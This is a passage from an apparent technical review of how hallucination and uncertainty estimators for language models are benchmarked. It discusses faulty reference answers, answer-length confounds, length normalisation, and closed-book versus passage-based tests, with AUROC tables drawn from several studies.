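- One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted alternatives are names for the Scottish county of Sutherland.
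- The reference answer to a question about the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal is "(Wild) at". It has apparently lost the "c" of "cat".
- Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year.
- One reads only "A Tale of Two Cities?" and expects the name Charles Dickens.

No judge can reliably mark answers against a faulty reference, and adding more judges won't help. Researchers should correct or remove questions with faulty references, ideally without looking at the uncertainty scores. They shouldn't automatically drop every question that divides the judges, because some will have sound references and borderline answers. A model may well be unsure on those questions, so removing them would make the test easier.

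### Tests that need no judge

Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that studies should rely less on question answering and add three kinds of test that avoid approximate marking.

The first kind uses tasks where a program can check the answer exactly. They name mathematics, code and constrained text, and ran experiments on the last two. For code they used BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, and counted a program as right only if it passed all its unit tests, which check what it does on prepared cases. For constrained text they used COLLIE, which asks for passages that meet stated requirements. For example, many different sentences would satisfy an instruction to write a ten-word sentence ending in "harbour", and a program can check each one by counting the words and checking the last. Many mathematical problems have a single number as the answer, which is just as easy to check.

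Reference answers help little on tasks like these because a correct response may share no meaning with the reference. When the researchers used LLM judges on COLLIE, most of the resulting rankings of estimators didn't match the ranking from exact checks. Only the largest judges came close, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example rather than as the expected answer.

Exact checks give the same mark every time and leave no threshold to adjust. The tasks were also hard enough to produce plenty of errors. The models got 7% to 35% of the code problems right, and 14% to 49% of the COLLIE ones. Current models would probably do better. An exact check can still give the wrong mark. For example, unit tests may miss a bug or reject a valid program that handles an unspecified case differently.

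The second kind, out-of-distribution detection, labels the questions instead of the answers. Each question either resembles those the model can reasonably be expected to handle, or is unlike its training data or has no known answer. The AUROC is then the probability that a question of the second type gets a higher uncertainty score than one of the first. Ielanskyi and colleagues found only two suitable datasets: Known-Unknowns, which contains questions without settled answers, and SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions about a passage.

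This test doesn't require anyone to mark answers, but its labels may not match the model's real uncertainty. If a model recognizes that a passage lacks the answer and replies "The passage doesn't say" every time, a low uncertainty score is appropriate, yet it counts against the estimator.

The third kind, perturbation detection, damages the prompt by a known amount. The researchers shuffled varying proportions of the words in CoQA and SQuAD 2.0 passages. For each question, they computed the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the proportion of words moved, then averaged the correlations over all questions. If the scores for one question are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the proportion increases from zero to three-quarters, the correlation is 1 because the score rises at every step. However, a model may still find the answer in a partly scrambled passage, in which case its uncertainty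 need not rise.

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared methods across all these tests using Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a set of games in which the method with the better result wins. No method led on every kind of test. EigenScore and sequence probability did well on code, and P(True) didn't stand out on any task. Adjusting for answer length made results worse almost everywhere but helped in perturbation detection.

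Researchers who want to know whether uncertainty predicts factual errors still need factual questions, with marks they have checked against human judgments. A program usually fails because of a mistake in logic or a misread instruction, and a constrained sentence may fail because the model miscounted. Shuffled passages show whether a score responds to damaged input. None of these alternative tests requires the model to recall who held an office or when a treaty took effect, so an estimator could do well on all of them and still give a low uncertainty score to an invented date of birth.

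## Does answer length predict errors by itself?

A correct answer can get both a high uncertainty score and a wrong mark just because it is long. If this happens often, an estimator can look good at finding errors when it mostly measures length. But longer answers can also really be wrong more often, since they contain more statements that could be false. A useful dataset lets researchers distinguish these real errors from correct answers marked wrong because of their length.

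### How a long correct answer comes to look wrong

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" when asked for the capital of Canada. Both answers are right. For simplicity, assume each word is one token. The model gives each city's name a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five words 0.95.

Sequence probability falls with every added word. "Canberra" has a sequence probability of 0.90, while the sentence about Ottawa has one of 0.70 because its five other words each multiply the probability by 0.95. The model assigns both city names a probability of 0.90, but the sentence gets a higher uncertainty score.

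ROUGE-L F1 also falls with every added word. If the reference answer is one word and an n-word reply contains it, the F1 is 2/(n + 1). This gives 1.00 for "Canberra" and 2/7, or 0.29, for the six-word sentence. At the common threshold of 0.3, a correct reply to such a question is counted as correct only if it has at most five words, so the sentence is counted as wrong.

A third answer shows how this affects the AUROC. The model is asked for the capital of Turkey and replies "Istanbul", with a probability of 0.80.

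| Answer | Sequence probability | ROUGE-L F1 | Mark from ROUGE-L | Mark from a good judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 1.00 | right | right |
| Istanbul | 0.80 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0.70 | 0.29 | wrong | right |

With the judge's marks, the one wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than "Canberra" but a lower one than the sentence about Ottawa, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. ROUGE-L mistakenly marks the Ottawa sentence wrong too. Both answers it marks wrong have higher uncertainty scores than "Canberra", so this one error raises the AUROC to 1, a perfect score. Using word count as the uncertainty score would give an AUROC of 0.75 with ROUGE-L's marks and 0.25 with the judge's.

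The distortion occurs only if both the score and the marking errors depend on length. The estimator and the correctness function work separately, so Santilli and colleagues argue that any link between the scores and the marking errors must come from a property of the question or answer that affects both. Length is the clearest example they found.

### Length as a rival to real detectors

Santilli and colleagues looked for this bias with eight uncertainty methods, seven correctness functions and four models of about seven billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, and included SQuAD's passages in the prompt. The models had to answer in one complete sentence, so even good answers were usually longer than the reference answers. For baselines, the researchers used the answer's length in tokens or characters as the uncertainty score.

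The length baselines were competitive with the real methods under word-overlap and embedding functions, but ranked last under LLM judges. These rankings are averages over all the models and datasets, so length may still have predicted errors well for one of them. The researchers suggest that the same bias could have inflated the rank of sequence probability in the 2023 paper that introduced the LM-Polygraph toolkit.

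Janiak and colleagues seem to disagree, claiming that simple length measures rival or exceed detectors such as semantic entropy. They tried the length of a single answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. They based the claim on an LLM judge's marks, so ROUGE's bias can't explain it. The figures supporting the claim match those for prompts with five worked examples.

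In that setting, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.773 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.732 for Mistral 7B. The best length measure was the standard deviation for Llama, at 0.751, and the average length for Mistral, at 0.713. Both of these measures beat EigenScore, and the average length easily beat perplexity for Mistral. But a length measure beat semantic entropy on only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied with it on another. The choice of length measure also mattered, since the standard deviation scored only 0.610 for Mistral. "Rival" is therefore a fair description, but "exceed" is mostly wrong for semantic entropy.

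The full results in the paper's appendix show how much the AUROCs depend on how answers are marked for correctness. The table gives AUROCs for the length of a single answer and for semantic entropy, averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

| Model and prompt | Length, ROUGE-L marks | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L marks | Length, judge's marks | Semantic entropy, judge's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
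| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.782 | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.751 | 0.643 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.742 | 0.671 | 0.773 |

With ROUGE-L marks, length scores higher than semantic entropy in three of the four rows. When the prompt has no examples, length has the highest average of the paper's nine detectors for both models. With the judge's marks, semantic entropy scores higher in every row, by 0.04 to 0.12.

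Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding or removing any facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC with ROUGE marks rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The formula for one-word references may explain why. After four repetitions, a one-word answer is five words long and still passes at a threshold of 0.3, but a two-word answer is ten words long and fails. With enough repetition, only answers that were very short to begin with pass, so the ROUGE-L marks become almost a test of length.

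Length still predicted errors to some extent when the judge graded the answers, with average AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.69. Refusals may account for part of this, because the study counted them as errors. When its prompt had examples, Llama declined 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of its errors there. A polite refusal can take nine or ten words, while many answers take one or two. However, Mistral declined only 11 TriviaQA questions in the same setting, and length's AUROC there was 0.729, the highest for either model. The researchers' explanation is that when a model gets something wrong, it adds context to keep its answer coherent, and one error then leads to others.

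The two studies may not conflict, because an estimator can come last in a ranking and still do better than chance. The prompts also differed. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible, so a long answer may have been a sign that something had gone wrong. The other study asked for every answer to be a sentence, which probably made length less informative.

### When longer responses really contain more errors

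Human annotators marked the errors in RAGTruth's responses, so overlap with a short reference answer could not have biased the marks. Longer responses still had more errors. Agnimo and colleagues divided Llama 2 13B's responses into fifths by length and found that the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty estimator they tested on those responses, which is based on the model's attention weights, had 0.69.

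Much of this could be because longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported passage, and a single one makes the whole response an error. Suppose a short response has a 27% chance of containing one. If errors occur independently and no more often per word in longer responses, a response six times as long has an 85% chance, because 1 − 0.73⁶ ≈ 0.85. Task type could also contribute, since RAGTruth's three tasks may differ in both response length and error rate.

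Within each fifth, length told the researchers very little. Its average AUROC there was only 0.54 to 0.57, a range that presumably covers the three models in the study. This is compatible with 0.75 overall because most of the pairs that make up an AUROC come from different fifths. To see how, suppose that the error rates of the five groups rise in even steps from 0.27 to 0.85:

- In about 65% of pairs, the wrong response is in a longer group than the right one, so length puts the pair in the right order.
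- In about 18%, the wrong response is in a shorter group, so length puts the pair in the wrong order.
- In the remaining 17%, both responses are in the same group, and length gets about 55% of these right.

Adding up the correctly ordered pairs gives an AUROC of about 0.74. Length therefore helps predict errors because short and long responses differ in error rate, but it does little to identify the bad responses among those of similar length.

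The same comparison shows which estimators rely on length. Sequence probability had an overall AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 2 13B, but within the fifths it fell near or below chance for both Llama models. For Mistral 7B, it stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, as did claim-conditioned probability, so it carried information beyond length for that model. The attention-based estimator's AUROC rose from 0.50 in the shortest fifth to 0.77 in the longest for Llama 2 13B, but it showed no such trend for Mistral.

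Agnimo and colleagues point out that grouping responses by length doesn't isolate a causal effect and leaves some variation in length within each group. Grouping at least prevents an estimator from getting credit for distinguishing a two-sentence answer from a full-page one.

### What length normalisation assumes

The most common correction divides the log-probability of an answer by its number of tokens, as perplexity does. Length-normalised entropy does the same for each sampled answer before calculating the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this division as assuming that expected uncertainty is the same for short and long answers.

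Correcting for length can reverse which of two answers appears more uncertain. Suppose a model answers one question with "yes", a single token with probability 0.5, and another with ten tokens, each with probability 0.9. The sequence probabilities are 0.50 and 0.35, so the longer answer appears more uncertain. Perplexity, which corrects for length, is 2.00 for "yes" and 1.11 for the longer answer, so "yes" appears more uncertain.

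Such reversals explain why normalisation mattered in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, but not in those on TriviaQA, where they barely vary. Dividing by length doesn't change the ranking if all the answers are equally long, and changes it little if their lengths are similar.

The marking may also have affected this result. Kuhn and colleagues note that longer answers may be more uncertain when the goal is to match a short reference, as on TriviaQA. Under their ROUGE-L threshold, extra words made a correct answer more likely to be marked wrong. A raw score rises with length, which helped it predict these marks, and normalisation removed that advantage. They found similar results for their method with exact match and ROUGE-1, but both also penalise extra words. The lack of an effect on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence about how normalisation would perform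 with a good judge.

Results from Agnimo and colleagues for Llama 2 13B show how much the effects of normalisation can vary. The table includes NonExistentRefusal, a *HalluLens* task whose questions are about things that don't exist. A response counts as an error unless the model declines to answer.

| Dataset | AUROC of token count | AUROC of sequence probability | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
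| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LongWiki | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

On LongWiki, 99.45% of this model's valid responses reached the 256-token limit, so dividing by length hardly changes how the responses are ranked, and perplexity and sequence probability have the same AUROC. On RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, perplexity's AUROC is well below 0.5, so wrong responses usually had lower perplexity than right ones. A model can decline in a sentence or two, while an invented description of a nonexistent shop can run for a fluent paragraph, with many predictable words that lower its perplexity.

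### Removing the trend with a regression

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that length-normalised scores still vary with length. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, news summaries from the XSum dataset, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. As outputs got longer, the uncertainty from sequence probability rose, but perplexity and average token entropy fell, because dividing by length had overcorrected.

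Their remedy is to estimate the trend from data instead of assuming it. The method first fits a straight line to uncertainty scores and output lengths on a training set:

predicted uncertainty = α × length + β

It then subtracts the predicted uncertainty from each new output's actual uncertainty score, which doesn't require marking the output as correct or incorrect. The residual is positive if the output is more uncertain than is typical for its length.

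For example, suppose α is 0.02 and β is 0.30. The line predicts 0.50 for a 10-token answer and 1.30 for a 50-token answer. If their actual scores are 0.80 and 1.20, the longer answer looks more uncertain. The residuals are 0.30 and −0.10, so the shorter answer looks more uncertain after the correction.

In translation, output length depends mostly on the length of the source sentence, and Vashurin and colleagues found little or no relation between length and quality in most of their translation tests. On GSM8K, however, longer solutions were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. On XSum, longer summaries scored slightly better.

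For those two tasks, they use a second version that fits another line, this time to quality and length, and also subtracts the predicted quality:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − predicted uncertainty − predicted quality

Suppose the second line predicts a quality of 0.90 for the 10-token answer and 0.40 for the 50-token answer. The corrected scores are −0.60 and −0.50, so the longer answer is again more uncertain. This version keeps the real connection between length and quality, but requires marked answers for the training set. The uncertainty and quality scores also have to be on comparable scales, or one will dominate the corrected score.

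The paper reports that the method consistently improved uncertainty estimates, including those that were already normalised. Gains from the second version should be interpreted cautiously, because it adds a predictor trained on marked answers to estimate how quality changes with length. A fair comparison would give the uncorrected estimator the same predictor, or at least test the predictor by itself.

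### When the correction removes useful information

Someone who wants to flag responses that contain any unsupported statement has good reason to use length. On the Llama 2 13B responses in RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, and replacing a score with its residual after correcting for length would discard that information. The corrected estimator might look worse simply because it no longer uses length, which did predict errors in those responses.

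If a researcher wants to know whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors, it makes sense to remove the effect of answer length, or at least to measure it separately. Counting tokens requires no access to the model's probabilities, so an uncertainty estimator that predicts errors no better than a token count adds nothing useful over the count.

Removing the entire effect of length may still go too far. If a model tends to write more when it doesn't know an answer, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, length partly reflects uncertainty, and comparing only answers of equal length hides some of what the estimator should detect. A study should therefore report results both before and after the correction. If an estimator's AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.55, readers can see that most of its success was associated with length, but not whether uncertainty caused the differences in length.

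Defining errors differently can also weaken the connection between length and errors. Agnimo and colleagues counted a RAGTruth response as an error only if annotators had highlighted at least 10% of its tokens. The number of errors for Llama 2 7B dropped from 1,207 to 516, because a long response with one bad phrase no longer counted as an error. Marking each claim separately makes this cutoff unnecessary.

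### Controls a dataset should allow

The easiest control is a length-only baseline, which any dataset allows. The researcher counts the tokens in each answer and calculates the AUROC of that count, using the same answers and marks as for the other estimators. Methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy, should also be compared with the average and standard deviation of length across those samples. To test whether an estimator's lead over length could be due to chance, Agnimo and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the responses and calculated the difference between the estimator's AUROC and that of length in each. Using the same resample for both scores prevents an easier set of responses from favouring one of them.

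Comparing answers within length bands demands more of the dataset, which must produce answers of varied length, with enough right and wrong ones in every band. RAGTruth has about 390 responses per fifth for each model, which is workable. A test with 400 questions and a 10% error rate has only 40 wrong answers, or about eight per fifth, so two wide bands would be safer than five narrow ones. A limit on output length can ruin the comparison, as it did for LongWiki. A trial run will show how many responses reach the limit, and raising it takes few resources compared with marking the answers.

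A third control is to ask the same questions twice, once for a phrase and once for a sentence. This changes the incidental length but not the required length. It suits factoid questions best, because asking for a shorter biography would remove facts as well as words. If an estimator does well only on the sentence answers, its success may come from the wording. Farquhar and colleagues ran each dataset twice, which allows this comparison, and repeating it takes little more than generating and marking a second set of answers.

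However, changing the prompt can affect more than answer length. When Janiak and colleagues added five short examples to Llama's prompt, its judged accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 43.2% to 29.2%, and its refusals rose from 139 to 692. A change in AUROC between those two runs could come from the different errors as easily as from the shorter answers. Researchers should report accuracy, refusals and actual answer lengths for both versions, since models often give long answers even when asked to be brief. They can also repeat the comparison on only the questions where the phrase and the sentence give the same answer, so that the marks stay the same and only the wording differs.

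## Does the dataset test recall or reading?

A model may answer a question without using the passage it was given. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a model that saw only the questions about a SQuAD passage on Super Bowl 50 still answered several correctly, because the game is so well known. If the same model sees the passage and answers correctly, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether the model read it or remembered it. A researcher who treats this as a reading test may be measuring the model's uncertainty about football facts it remembers.

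Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, observe that many datasets with source texts don't ensure that answering the questions requires those texts. The problem probably gets worse as models grow. In *NanoKnow*, a passage containing the answer made every model more accurate, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models because they could already answer more of the questions without it.

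The opposite mistake is to test an estimator closed-book and then present the result as if it applied to answering from documents. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.828 for semantic entropy with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA without passages, but 0.614 with the same model on SQuAD with passages. A company that wants to catch errors in answers about contracts would be badly misled by the higher figure. The dataset's name doesn't show which kind of test was run, since some researchers run SQuAD with its passages and others, such as Farquhar and colleagues, run it without them.

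### What an error shows

The meaning of an error depends on whether the model already knew the fact and whether the prompt supplied a text containing it.

| | No text supplied | Text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | It failed to recall something it had learned | It misread the text, got distracted by other material in it, or followed its memory against the text |
| The model doesn't know the fact | It guessed instead of admitting ignorance | It misread the text or added something the text doesn't support |

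Closed-book studies mostly target the errors a model makes when it doesn't know a fact and has no text to read. The cleanest test of reading is to give the model a text and ask about a fact it doesn't already know, because a right answer must then come from the text or a lucky guess. If the model already knows the fact, a right answer could come from the text or from memory.

Supplying a text can also make a model miss questions it could answer without one. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports accuracy on such questions separately. When the prompt included partly irrelevant passages from HotpotQA, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to use retrieved text answered only 66.5% of them correctly. The paper's own training method raised this to 78.5%.

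To use the table, a researcher has to find out what the model knows, usually by asking it questions closed-book. One right answer could be luck, so *HACK* (2025) collects six answers to each question, one by always taking the most probable token and five with some randomness. It counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference, and it concentrates on questions where all six answers are right or none are, because the model's knowledge is clearest there. Exact matching will put some known facts in the wrong row, because the model may use another name for the right answer.

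If all six answers are right, they agree with each other, so semantic entropy on those samples is bound to be low. A researcher who calls these facts "known" and then uses the same samples to report that the model was certain about them has measured the same thing twice. It is safer to use the closed-book answers only to sort the questions, and to draw fresh samples for the uncertainty scores.

Ridder and colleagues avoid the check by asking about facts that are too recent for the models to have learned. Their dataset, RAGognize, uses Wikipedia statements whose references date from after 23 May 2024. This works only for models trained before that date, so testing newer models requires newer facts. A recent reference can also support an old fact, such as a 2025 obituary that gives someone's birthplace, so it's still worth asking a sample of the questions closed-book.

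The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* offer another way to study reading without recall, because they were trained on anonymized text and learned few facts. On questions that came with a text, AUROC was 0.781 for one such model and 0.742 for an ordinary counterpart. This suggests that stored facts make a model's confidence a slightly worse guide to how well it has read, although the two models also made different errors.

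### Estimators that change places between datasets

Agnimo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the two kinds of task, testing 46 estimators. RAGTruth was the reading task, and the three tasks from *HalluLens* (PreciseWikiQA, LongWiki and NonExistentRefusal) were closed-book. The table gives the AUROCs of seven estimators, averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Estimator | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
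|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Semantic density resembles semantic entropy but measures how similar the sampled answers are instead of sorting them into groups. It was among the best estimators on PreciseWikiQA but did worse than chance on RAGTruth.

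To compare whole rankings, Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of estimators and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Ignoring ties, tau is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

For example, on RAGTruth, AttentionScore ranks first, followed by sequence probability, perplexity and semantic entropy. On PreciseWikiQA, sequence probability ranks first, followed by semantic entropy, perplexity and AttentionScore. Of the six pairs these four methods form, only two keep their order: sequence probability stays ahead of both perplexity and semantic entropy. Tau is therefore (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

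The next table gives the results for all the estimators. The last column shows the share of pairs that keep their order, (1 + τ)/2.

| Comparison | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different datasets | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
| LongWiki, different models | 0.71 | 86% |
| PreciseWikiQA, different models | 0.66 | 83% |
| RAGTruth, different models | 0.34 | 67% |
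| NonExistentRefusal, different models | 0.30 | 65% |

If you know which of two estimators is better on one dataset, you can predict which is better on another only slightly more often than chance. Agreement among the useful estimators may be even lower, because a few poor ones ranked near the bottom almost everywhere, which raises tau. Two estimators based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response's internal representation is, were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

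The choice of model also matters on RAGTruth, where sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama 2 7B. A ranking from one model's reading test is therefore a weak guide to the ranking for another model.

It's tempting to conclude that reading and recall need different estimators, but the experiment can't show that. Three of the four datasets are closed-book, so the average over different datasets presumably includes comparisons between one recall task and another. The datasets also differ in several other ways:

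| | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt document or question | 698 tokens | 38 tokens |
| Average length of the response or reference answer | 194 tokens | 6 tokens |
| Who marked the answers | Human annotators | An LLM judge |
| What counts as an error | One unsupported passage anywhere in the response | A wrong answer |
| Error rate | 57% to 67% | 86% to 93% |

Length alone could explain much of semantic entropy's failure on RAGTruth, since long responses, like biographies, each tend to form their own group. Counting the groups had an AUROC of 0.73 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.48 on RAGTruth, about what you'd expect if the count were nearly always the same. Errors in RAGTruth may also be harder to find. Even AlignScore, which compares a response with a reference text, reached only 0.71 there in its better version, compared with 0.90 on PreciseWikiQA. Agnimo and colleagues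 acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effects of the task, the definition of an error and how the responses were produced.

### The same questions with and without the passage

A fairer comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only whether the model sees the text. Tong and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B on 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They also tested 500 TriviaQA questions, but only without a text. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC for Llama first, then for Qwen.

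| Estimator | SQuAD with passage | SQuAD without passage | TriviaQA without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.614 / 0.533 | 0.766 / 0.669 | 0.828 / 0.817 |
| P(True) | 0.576 / 0.650 | 0.703 / 0.719 | 0.864 / 0.849 |
| EV, based on embeddings of the answers | 0.755 / 0.702 | 0.728 / 0.634 | 0.838 / 0.807 |
| Semantic reformulation entropy | 0.711 / 0.705 | 0.806 / 0.754 | 0.871 / 0.887 |

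Semantic reformulation entropy, their own method, samples answers to several rewordings of the question and groups them with a more elaborate procedure. With Llama, it ranked first without the passage, and semantic entropy also beat EV. With the passage, EV beat both, leading semantic entropy by 0.14. The best estimator can therefore change even when the model and the questions stay the same.

Tong and colleagues write that the low AUROC with passages "reflects rare hallucinations". Errors were certainly rare. The paper doesn't list error rates, but its F1 scores give a rough upper limit. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the error rate, so the best achievable F1 can't be much lower than that. The lowest F1 with passages was 0.276 for Llama and 0.139 for Qwen, so the error rates were at most about 16% and 7%, or 80 and 37 errors. Without the passage, the same calculation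 allows error rates of over 70%.

Rare errors make an AUROC less precise, but they don't lower it by themselves. With 37 errors, the margin around an AUROC of 0.533 is about ±0.10.

When errors are rare, marking mistakes can lower the measured AUROC more. If an estimator has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the correctness function mismarks a random 5% of answers, the measured AUROC would be about 0.76 at an error rate of 72%, and 0.68 at 7%. This difference is roughly half the drop in semantic entropy's AUROC. Mismarking can't explain the whole drop, because EV did better with the passage for both models, and random mismarking should have lowered its AUROC too. Most likely, some of the errors that remain when a model has the passage are of a kind that semantic entropy detects poorly.

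The results without the passage need care too. Some SQuAD questions make no sense without their passage, which can make an estimator look better than it is. SQuAD 2.0 also includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the paper doesn't explain how it marked answers to those. The choice of recall dataset can matter as much as the choice between recall and reading. Removing the passage from SQuAD raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Qwen by 0.136, and switching from there to TriviaQA, also without passages, raised it by another 0.148.

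Researchers can also measure how much a single answer depends on the passage. *ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) compares the perplexity of an answer with and without the passage in the prompt. Suppose an answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 without the passage and 0.95 with it. The perplexity falls from 100 to 1.05, so the passage clearly made the difference. If the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the perplexity barely changes, and researchers can't tell from the comparison whether the model read the passage carefully or ignored it.

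A model can draw on a passage and still misread it, so reliance on the prompt doesn't guarantee correctness. Agnimo and colleagues tested an estimator that compares each token's probability with and without the whole prompt and treats a small difference as a warning. Its average AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.33, well below chance.

### Do attention-based detectors suit reading?

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested detectors separately on intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, using six open models. The extrinsic tests used PreciseWikiQA and questions about nonexistent things. The intrinsic tests used unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and two parts of the FaithEval dataset, one with passages that contradict common knowledge and one with passages that contradict themselves.

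Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic questions but poorly on the intrinsic ones. The researchers attribute this to the model giving varied answers when it lacks a fact, but similar answers each time when a faulty passage misleads it. Attention-based detectors did best on the intrinsic questions.

These detectors build on a method called RAUQ, which calculates a running confidence as the model writes:

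confidence in this token = α × token probability + (1 − α) × attention × confidence in the previous token

Here "attention" is the weight the model gives to the previous token, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The method averages the negative logarithms of these confidences for each layer and takes the highest average as the uncertainty score. Hajji and colleagues' input version replaces attention to the previous token with average attention to the prompt. The idea is that a model that gives the passage little attention is probably relying on memory.

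For Qwen 2.5 7B on the self-contradicting passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and perplexity 0.504. The input version of RAUQ had 0.722, but the original RAUQ, which doesn't measure attention to the passage, had 0.709. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from something other than measuring that attention. The researchers also chose α to maximize AUROC on the benchmarks they were testing, an advantage that semantic entropy and perplexity didn't have.

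None of the questions with self-contradicting passages has a valid answer, so refusing is right and answering is wrong. An estimator can succeed on such a set just by giving refusals lower scores than answers, and a search for phrases such as "cannot be determined" might do equally well. The results also don't carry over to RAGTruth, where Agnimo and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.44 for RAUQ and 0.69 for AttentionScore. Both methods use attention, so "use attention for reading" is too broad a rule. The evidence against relying on semantic entropy for reading is firmer, because semantic entropy did poorly in all three studies, although length makes the RAGTruth result harder to interpret.

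### Passages that contradict common knowledge

When a passage contradicts the answer a model gives from memory, reading and recall lead to different answers, which makes them possible to distinguish. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses 400 such examples each from NQ-Swap and ConflictQA. The researchers first asked each model the question without the passage to get its remembered answer. They then added the passage and compared the probabilities of the remembered answer and the passage's answer. Qwen 3 8B gave the passage's answer the higher probability in 88% of NQ-Swap examples and 98% of ConflictQA examples.

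This suggests that the model is reading the supplied text, but it may leave few errors for testing uncertainty. If the model's own written answers followed the same pattern, 400 examples would give about 48 errors on NQ-Swap and only 8 on ConflictQA.

The instructions matter too. Bang and colleagues point out that when a text contradicts a well-known fact, someone has to decide whether it is more important for the application to follow the text or to be accurate. Starting a question with "According to the passage" makes it clear that the model should follow the text. Without that phrase, a model that corrects a false passage may be doing what most users would want.

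The edit has to be thorough. If someone changes a company's founding year from 1998 to 2001 but leaves a sentence about its tenth anniversary in 2008, the passage supports both years and neither answer is clearly wrong.

### Passages with the answer removed

Removing the answer from a prompt's passages tests whether the model detects that it's missing. RAGognize does this with pairs of prompts. Both prompts contain passages on similar subjects, but one includes the passage with the needed fact in place of an irrelevant passage. The dataset has 2,315 answerable prompts and 2,308 unanswerable ones. Four models responded to every prompt, giving 18,492 responses, and a language model labeled the unsupported tokens. One person checked 100 of the responses, and the labels had an F1 of 95.4%, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

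The pairs produce plenty of errors. Llama 2 7B had a hallucination rate of 57%, which fell to 13% after Ridder and colleagues trained it to detect hallucinations while it wrote. Newer models will probably refuse more often.

Anyone who removes answers from existing passages should look for every mention. To make sure its passages contain the answer, *UniKnow* (2025) extracts a 100-word portion around each place where the answer appears. The same search finds the mentions to delete, but it won't catch other wordings, so someone should read a sample of the edited passages.

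Answerable and unanswerable prompts also need separate AUROCs. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the answerable prompts and 90% of the unanswerable ones, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that an uncertainty estimator gives every unanswerable prompt a higher score than every answerable one, but scores at random within each group. Its AUROC is 0.90 on the combined set but only 0.50 within each group, because it detects missing evidence but can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones among prompts of the same kind.

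### One question under four conditions

Hajji and colleagues mention a passage that gives 2001 instead of 1998 as the year Google was founded. The table shows the question "According to the passage, in what year did Google's founders start the company?" under every condition, leaving out "According to the passage" when there is no passage. The sampled answers are invented, and the entropy is calculated from the share of samples giving each answer.

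| Condition | Right answer | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 1998 | 1998 ten times | 0 |
| Passage gives 1998 | 1998 | 1998 ten times | 0 |
| Passage gives 2001 | 2001 | 1998 six times, 2001 four times | 0.67 |
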